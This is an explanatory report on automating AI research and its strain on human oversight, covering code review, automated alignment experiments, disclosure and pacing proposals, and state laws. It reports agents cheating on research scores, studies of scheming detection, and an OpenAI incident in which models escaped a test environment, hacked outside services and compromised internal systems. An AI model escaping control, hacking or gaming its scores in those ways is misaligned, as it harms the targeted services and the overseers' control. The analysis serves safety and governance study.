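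So far the outside economy is broadly what the research-first view would predict. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is weak support, because new technologies usually spread slowly whatever their makers intend. The research-first view would be less plausible if models improved at law, management or sales as fast as at research engineering, and if businesses could put them to work without much new data. Models' scores in different fields are already correlated, which is some evidence against the view. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether new models need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar job. If they do, an AI that first learned to do AI research could quickly learn other work, and the delay would be short.

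## Experiments and incidents that bear on human oversight

If AI research speeds up long before the rest of the economy changes, the companies' own staff will do most of the work of keeping it safe. Toner and colleagues worry that people will understand less of the research and have less time to react to it. Researchers already struggle to understand everything that current models produce, and competition gives companies a reason not to wait for people to catch up. The gap between a company's internal models and its released ones may also widen, which would leave outsiders judging the risks by looking at older models.

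Automating research engineering first makes the research even harder to understand, because agents can produce code and experiments much faster than people can evaluate them, and their research judgment is still unreliable.

### Code review at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck now that Claude writes most of the company's code. Once Claude's code is as good as that of its human engineers, the company expects people to stop writing code entirely and only review it. In May 2026, many of its staff thought Claude's code was already about as good as human code. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

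In response, Anthropic now also has Claude review proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. When Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. That is a real gain, since those bugs had all reached users. But the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms it raises.

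As a rough calculation, suppose engineers merge eight times as much code as before, and bugs get past human reviewers at the same rate per line. Eight times as many bugs then get through. If an automated reviewer catches a third of those, more than five times as many as before still reach users. The automated reviewer would have to catch seven out of eight to keep the number from rising.

The true increase is probably smaller, because some of the extra code is for minor internal tools whose bugs never reach a customer. But people with eight times as much code to read may read less carefully. Anthropic's test also used old code that its own engineers had written, and a copy of Claude reviewing another copy's code may share the other's blind spots and miss a larger fraction of the bugs.

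People can sometimes check the result without reading the code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The drop in the error rate is enough to confirm that the fixes reduced those errors. But it wouldn't reveal a fix that had weakened security elsewhere, so this kind of check works only for harms that the company already measures.

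### The weak-to-strong experiment

AI companies reply that AI can speed up safety research too. OpenAI gives this as one reason for building an automated researcher, and Anthropic tested the idea in an experiment it published in April. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes the experiment, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the details.

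The agents worked on how to train a student model that is more capable than its teacher, when the teacher can't always tell whether the student's answers are right. People may face this problem with future AI. Wen and colleagues used a small language model as the teacher, standing in for people, and a larger one as the student. In the main task, the models picked the better of two chatbot answers. The teacher labeled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the student learned from those labels. The student may copy the teacher's mistakes, or it may draw on its earlier training to do better than the teacher.

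The score is the share of the performance gap that a training method recovers:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best possible accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best possible accuracy is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the best possible accuracy is 80 percent, a method that brings the student to 70 percent has recovered half of the gap.

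Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap, which in this example would bring the student to 64.6 percent. Nine Claude agents then worked in parallel for five days, sharing code and findings on a forum. They recovered 97 percent, which would bring the student to 79.4 percent. This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

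The comparison favors the agents somewhat. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in 112 hours between them. The researchers also kept to existing methods, while the agents could try anything. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever method happened to do well on that test. But luck doesn't explain most of the result, because the agents' best method also recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics and 47 percent on code. Their second-best method worked on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

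People chose the problem and designed the score. Anthropic says it picked this problem because success has a single objective measure. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. More detailed instructions reduced the agents' progress. Agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did worse than agents that could run a small test of an idea before committing to it.

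The success didn't clearly carry over to Anthropic's own models. When the team tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's normal training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of measuring which answer the model preferred. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents work with.

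The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified such results, but they hadn't predicted any of these tricks, despite trying hard to make the tasks resistant to cheating. Someone giving agents a less familiar problem would probably miss more of them.

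### A follow-up on ten known failures

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a stronger result. The study covered ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving up a true answer to agree with the user). For each behavior, five Claude agents looked for ways to train it out of a small model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip, and the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general tasks.

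The agents' leading methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark they had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size, and in almost every case to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, in an average of 6.4 hours.

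Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas each agent result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents that began with a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Once someone has built a good set of tests, many cheap automated attempts may make up for weak research judgment.

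The follow-up also gives some reason to think such methods can work on frontier models. In an early trial, Claude agents trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model came close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. Anthropic's usual safety training also has aims those scores don't measure. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in about 38 of 1,601 agent runs (2.4 percent). That is few enough for people to examine, although the figure includes only detected cheating.

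### Safety questions without a score

Neither experiment addressed whether a new model is safe, a question a company faces before relying on it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could get this question badly wrong even if they weren't trying to deceive anyone. The coauthors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They imagine a program in which agents help estimate how likely the next model is to be scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

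Researchers can't check that estimate by giving a possibly dangerous model real power, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply about untested situations. People are often bad at such judgments, and training agents to win people's approval doesn't correct errors that people fail to notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, an agent might choose a file name that reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested, and a reviewer might not think to check for that.

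Combining many studies adds a further problem, because their errors may not be independent. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming, and ten studies then find no sign of it. Each study has a 30 percent chance of missing a scheming model and no chance of flagging an honest one. If the studies' errors are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 1 in 170,000. But suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, which has a 10 percent chance of being false, and every study would miss the scheming if it were. The chance then falls only to about 1 in 11, and another hundred studies of the same kind would barely change it. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case. Copies of one model can write a great many studies, and they are especially likely to share an assumption.

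Capabilities research has less of this problem because its goals are usually easy to measure. Anthropic also says alignment research often involves "fuzzier" problems. Companies have trained their agents mostly on tasks with clear scores, so they probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research. An automated researcher can do both kinds of work, as OpenAI says, but it may not do them equally well.

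Anthropic's best answer is that progress on a scored problem could help with unscored ones. Weak-to-strong training is a way to teach a model when nobody can fully check its answers. If agents found a version that worked across many fields, Anthropic could use it, with people in place of the weak teacher, to train models to judge less clear-cut questions, such as whether a research project has a sensible scope. Those models could then do a better job of scoring safety research.

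This would answer much of the objection, but someone would first have to show that the method works on fuzzy questions. In the April experiment, Wen and colleagues had the correct answers, so they knew how much of the gap the agents had recovered. Nobody can calculate that score for a question with no agreed answer, so researchers would have to trust that the method still works. The attempt on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no clear gain, even though the researchers could measure the result.

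Bowkis and colleagues suggest some tests of weak-to-strong training. Non-experts could supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, so that the experts could check how well the supervision worked. Researchers could also use finished research projects too recent for the model to have seen. If weak-to-strong training failed these tests, a company would have little reason to trust it on harder questions. Passing wouldn't prove that it works on models better than any expert, but it would be much better evidence than another high benchmark score.

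A more modest case for automated safety research is that it can save people time. Wen and colleagues point out that every hour a person spends on a well-specified problem is taken from vaguer problems that need human judgment. Agents can free some of those hours, as long as reviewing their work doesn't use them up.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a riskier version of the argument. He thinks the best reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn calls this circular because it responds to the danger of powerful AI by building more powerful AI. It isn't strictly circular if the defenses arrive before the danger, but a company can't count on that when capabilities are easier to improve than safety.

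### OpenAI's pause in training

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also discovered that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. On July 20 it shut down a service that training runs depended on, then restored it with many more restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned run was still on hold on August 18.

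Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and some training runs in which models used tools had no such monitoring. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for its stronger models. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Close oversight therefore takes chips and staff time away from research, and a company racing competitors will want to limit both.

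On August 7, OpenAI found early evidence that its new Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, which led to restrictions that cut the chips allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2 percent in a week. OpenAI reports that its allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed, and that the total hardly changed.

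| Models | Share of chips before | Chips a week later, on the same scale |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class | 25 | 10 |
| All others | 75 | 88 |
| Total | 100 | 98 |

Rules aimed at single models may therefore do little to slow research. Restricting Astra may well have made work on it safer, as intended, but researchers had other uses for the chips, so the company kept training and experimenting at almost the same scale. A rule meant to slow research would have to limit a company's total research computing, as Tadepalli's argument suggests, or cover all its models above some level of ability. OpenAI similarly says that discussions about the pace of AI should consider what happens to the chips that a restriction frees.

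OpenAI's researchers worked under the August restrictions only briefly before the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. A longer restriction might have left them short of good alternatives.

### Proposals for disclosure

Outsiders know about the movement of chips only because OpenAI chose to publish it. But Kahn reports that in early September, evidence emerged that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had failed to disclose.

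OpenAI says the law should require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. The proposal dates from *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI's June 2026 plan for federal regulation. Under the plan, a federal testing center would have to evaluate the most capable models, but it could only recommend safeguards, not block a release, according to a summary quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. The federal rules would also override state laws, which would suit a company that wants predictable rules and few outside vetoes.

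The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the plan with the same title, objects that the plan's obligations depend on earlier steps it doesn't spell out. For example, a duty to report progress in self-improvement would mean little until regulators had chosen a measure, because Anthropic's measures of its own acceleration range from about twofold to eightfold. OpenAI has since asked for shared measures as part of mandatory national regulation.

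Toner and colleagues suggest that companies could report how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, how often people review or correct the agents' work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. A rising share of computing power for AI-designed experiments would suggest that a company had begun to trust its agents' judgment as well as their code. Companies could give the government the details in private and publish a general account. This might avoid part of the problem METR had with Anthropic, which removed most of the best evidence from the public report to keep it from rivals.

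Legal duties to report could also backfire. Workshop participants with government experience said companies were already willing to share information informally. If the law prescribed what companies had to report, their lawyers might stop staff from saying anything more. Toner and colleagues also suggest protecting whistleblowers at AI companies. Most existing protections are for people who report illegal conduct, but an employee might be alarmed by a use of AI that breaks no law.

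### Calls to pace automated research

Companies can disclose that research is speeding up, but disclosure doesn't give people more time to respond. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. The signatories warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

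Many of the signatories lead the work they are warning about. An executive who saw coding agents only as a product would have little reason to sign, so the statement is some evidence that these leaders expect AI to accelerate research. The evidence is limited because signing carried little risk for them. The request doesn't bind any company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

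The signatories are also a minority of staff, at about 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind, according to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, thought the statement far too soft because it never says plainly that AI could destroy civilization. Mowshowitz agrees that it is soft but thinks stronger wording would have lost it important signatures.

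Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other companies near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. One company could pause right away, but that would mostly change who was ahead. A joint pause would require companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic expects a pause to be very hard to verify, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. OpenAI's experience in August points to another difficulty, which is that an inspector could confirm that a company had stopped a training run and still miss that it had moved the chips to other research.

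In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), Bores, Gounardes and three other legislators called on AI companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. The five sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California. They still want governments to act, but they expect AI to advance faster than governments can, so they asked the companies to start without waiting. Five weeks earlier, the companies' employees had asked the government to build the tools for a slowdown.

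### What the law requires of internal use

A company can use a model for research for months before releasing it, or never release it. Laws that apply only when a model reaches the public would therefore miss much of the automation of AI research. Toner and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act may not cover models that American companies use only internally and outside the EU.

Illinois's July 2026 law covers internal use more directly. It concerns models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Those risks include a model escaping its developer's control, as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) notes. The trade publication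 MeriTalk SLG reports that the plan must cover how developers govern internal use of frontier models. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it must also include security for unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a model.

Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which California and New York don't. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a plan and undergo audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is two months after those duties begin.

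The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own plan. If the plan contains a threshold for research acceleration, as Anthropic's safety policy does, an auditor may have to examine how the company applied it. Without such a threshold, the auditor has much less to check. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues found that California's law and the EU's code of practice did little to reveal how far companies had automated their research. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the requirements of the three state laws as nearly identical, so the Illinois law probably adds little on this point beyond the audit.

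The state laws also fit AI research poorly because they focus on individual large models. A frontier model that does research would normally be large enough to be covered, but it can run thousands of experiments on models far below the size limit. Together, those smaller models help the company build a much more capable successor, even though each may be harmless on its own.
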